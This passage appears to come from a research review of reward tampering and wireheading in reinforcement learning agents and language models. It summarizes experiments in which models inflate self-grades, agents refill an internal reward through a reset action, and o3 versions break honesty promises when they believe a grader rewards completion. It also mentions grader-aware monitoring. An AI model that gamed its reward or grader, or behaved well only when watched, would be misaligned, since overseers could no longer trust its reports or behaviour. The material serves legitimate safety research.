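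Suppose the worker has learned the rewards of $r_0$, then happens to install $r_1$ and receives 1 for idling. The copy that learns from this experience will idle, which scores 0 under the worker's current estimates. The copy that does not learn from it will work and score 6, so the worker discards the experience. If a better tool instead raised the reward for work to 0.9, both copies would work and score 6, and the worker would keep the experience. Under this method, the worker treats learning as a form of self-modification and evaluates it as a realistic agent would.

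If the score is always within $\varepsilon$ of a policy's true worth, accepting an experience can make the forecast policy worse by at most $2\varepsilon$. This limits the harm from each experience, but small losses could still add up over many experiences.

Opryshko and colleagues tried the method in seven environments, each with a flaw in its reward:

| Environment | Flaw |
|---|---|
| Box moving | A cell pays 5, but exploiting it pushes the box the wrong way |
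| Absent supervisor | A forbidden shortcut costs reward only when a supervisor is there |
| Tomato watering | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and diamonds | A switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to 10 |
| Robot arm | Staying in a small region for 15 steps pays 50 |
| Four-legged robot | Hitting the ground hard at speed pays a bonus |
| Running robot | Lowering its front tip at speed pays a bonus |

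The underlying program was a neural-network form of Q-learning in the first four and a related method for continuous movements in the robot tasks. These programs exploited the flaws when they ran without the check. With the check, their average performance over ten runs, measured by the intended reward, was comparable to that of programs that received the intended reward directly. Agents that stopped learning before they met the flaw did substantially worse on the robot tasks.

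The check was not always necessary. Opryshko and colleagues also froze the reward model early and trained the agent on its predictions, without checking new experience. This worked as well as training on the intended reward in five of the seven environments. But it failed in the absent supervisor environment, where nine of ten runs did worse than the worst run trained on the intended reward.

The agent needs some initial experience free of the flaw, since otherwise its estimates don't distinguish progress from exploitation. In the box-moving task, 300 training steps in a safe version were enough for every run, but the method gave no protection without any such steps. In the tomato-watering task, the method worked only with a simulator that tracked the real tomatoes. In the absent-supervisor task, drawing ten supervisors instead of one made the check less reliable, although this changed only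 what the agent saw. Training also took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot tasks.

The method also preserves mistakes the agent has already learned. If a boat-racing agent has come to value the boosts along the track, the check won't stop it from circling to collect them. The agent could also reject experience that would correct that mistake, just as the considering agent avoids the user.

### Models that set their own grades

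An action that always gives the maximum reward is optimal for an agent that maximizes received reward, which is also the conclusion of earlier arguments about tampering. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a version of this and then test whether trained models behave this way. They trained two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarize news. Training lasted 500 rounds under each of three conditions. In the first, the reward was an outside measure of accuracy. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

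On summaries, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 when it graded itself, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward, both were about 0.20. Self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by 0.55 when they did not, so more than half of the excess appeared even when inflated grades earned no reward. On film reviews, where answers are clearly right or wrong, the excess was only about 0.20 when self-grades set the reward. The second model still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

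These results fit the theorem, but tampering is unusually easy to learn in this setting. A model that already gives itself high grades doesn't have to discover how to tamper, and training makes those grades more common. The experiment doesn't show that the models understood where their reward came from, or that they would look for a less obvious way to increase it.

### A reward the agent can refill

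Limiting the reward an agent can get from tampering may not remove the danger. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* with an agent that has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agent also has needs for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows over time and falls when the matching event occurs. If $D_t$ is the sum of the squared needs at step $t$, the internal reward for that step is $D_t - D_{t+1}$. As with potential-based shaping, the terms in between cancel, so the total internal reward over an episode of $T$ steps is $D_0 - D_T$, which is at most 0.75. Discounting can't raise this limit. An extra action resets all three needs to zero, but however often the agent uses it, an episode that doesn't reach the goal is worth at most 0.75. Reaching the goal quickly adds almost 1 to the internal reward. Metoyer checked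 200 layouts of each task and found that the best solutions beat 0.75 on every one. Where the reset was available, these solutions used it once or twice and then went to the goal, for a discounted total of at least 1.46.

The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that adjusts a policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. They learned the first task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. The agents that failed earned about 0.7 per episode, less than half of what was available. In a second task with a locked room, agents learned the task in all 20 runs without the reset action and in none of 20 with it.

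The agents' choices stayed close to random, and in two of the four settings they pressed the reset less often than a random agent would, so they had not simply become addicted to it. Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent choosing at random among seven actions presses the reset about 91 times in a 640-step episode, which keeps its needs low and earns nearly all the reward available from them. Only reaching the goal could add much more, and a random agent rarely reaches it.

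In one setting, all 20 runs succeeded when the agent had an internal reward it couldn't refill, compared with 11 of 20 with the task reward alone and 1 of 20 when the agent could use the reset to refill the internal reward. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored success in every run. The study covers two small tasks and one learning method, so other methods might do better. But the reward's optimum doesn't explain the failure, since the best policy in the layouts Metoyer checked completes the task.

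### Do trained agents want reward?

A widely debated argument from 2022 is that reward shapes a trained agent without becoming what the agent wants. This argument prompted the discussion in *when is reward ever the optimization target*. In methods such as PPO, a high reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's computations about rubbish and bins. If the robot later realizes that it could press the button itself, it can also foresee that doing so would train it to press buttons and neglect the rubbish. That would be worse by its present aims, so it has the realistic agent's reason to leave its reward alone.

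The convergence theorems don't refute this argument, because they assume that the agent keeps trying every action. A person who never takes a drug doesn't become addicted to it, however rewarding it would be. Selection for high reward doesn't refute it either, because it favors anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly. The agent that ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin is an example.

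The writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Evolution strategies are one example, since they compare policies by total reward. But an algorithm can select policies by reward without producing a policy that represents reward. The policy that deceived the supervisor, for example, only had to behave differently in simulation and in reality.

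The 2022 argument rested partly on the assumption that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. That assumption no longer holds for language models, which are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning starts. The argument's author conceded in 2025 that training might strengthen such thoughts.

It is hard to tell from behavior whether a learning agent is seeking reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes *reward-hacking* (getting high reward in unintended ways) from *reward-seeking* (reasoning about what would be rewarded and acting on it). A boat that circles endlessly for points in a racing game is hacking its reward without any concept of reward. A model that refrains from cheating only because a grader might notice is seeking reward while behaving as intended.

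In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) change a model's beliefs to test whether it seeks reward. They train one copy of the model on invented documents in which the automatic grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while the developer's leaders want honesty. They train a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If the model cares what the grader rewards, the copies should behave differently. Changing only the belief about the grader would not be enough, because the model might infer that its users want the same thing.

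They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version already broke the promise about as often before reading any documents, so the largest change came from believing that the grader rewards honesty. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on choices such as quotation mark style tended to grow during training, while the balance between other authorities changed comparatively little. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

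Højmark and colleagues also review signs of reward-seeking in other models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, for instance, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one.

The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Differences in the variety of training might explain the conflicting results, though nobody has shown that they do. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training favors reward-seeking. Suppose 1,000 training steps are spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A habit useful for only one kind is reinforced in 100 steps, while a habit of working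 out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000.

The o3 experiments are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behavior depend on what it thinks will be rewarded. They don't show that the model values reward for its own sake, because a model that seeks a grader's approval as a means to something else also fits the definition. Breaking a promise to score well is different from seizing control of the score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that trained models might pursue things close to reward instead of reward itself, which would pose different risks.

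### From optimal agents to trained ones

The theorems about self-modification assume an agent that maximizes a known sum. We don't know what sum a trained agent maximizes, or whether it maximizes one at all. A proof that tampering is optimal is a good basis for predicting behavior when the agent tampers often during training and always gains by it, as the self-grading models did. It is a much weaker basis when the agent has never tampered, because the agent's aims then depend on how it generalizes from other rewards.

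A proof that the best policy leaves the reward alone, or does the task anyway, offers limited reassurance. Metoyer's agents failed to find that policy in most runs. Theorem 16 of Everitt and co-authors, on realistic agents, applies to a trained model only if the model evaluates its future by stable aims of its own. The later o3 version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about its grader.

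Optimal behavior may still predict how an agent responds to incentives. In a simplified version of Metoyer's first task, the optimal agent stops using the reset once the penalty for each press exceeds about 0.011. With a penalty of 0.01, the trained agents kept pressing and only 3 of 20 learned the task. With a penalty of 0.1, they almost stopped pressing and all 20 learned it. Metoyer had predicted that they would keep pressing at 0.1 and fail.
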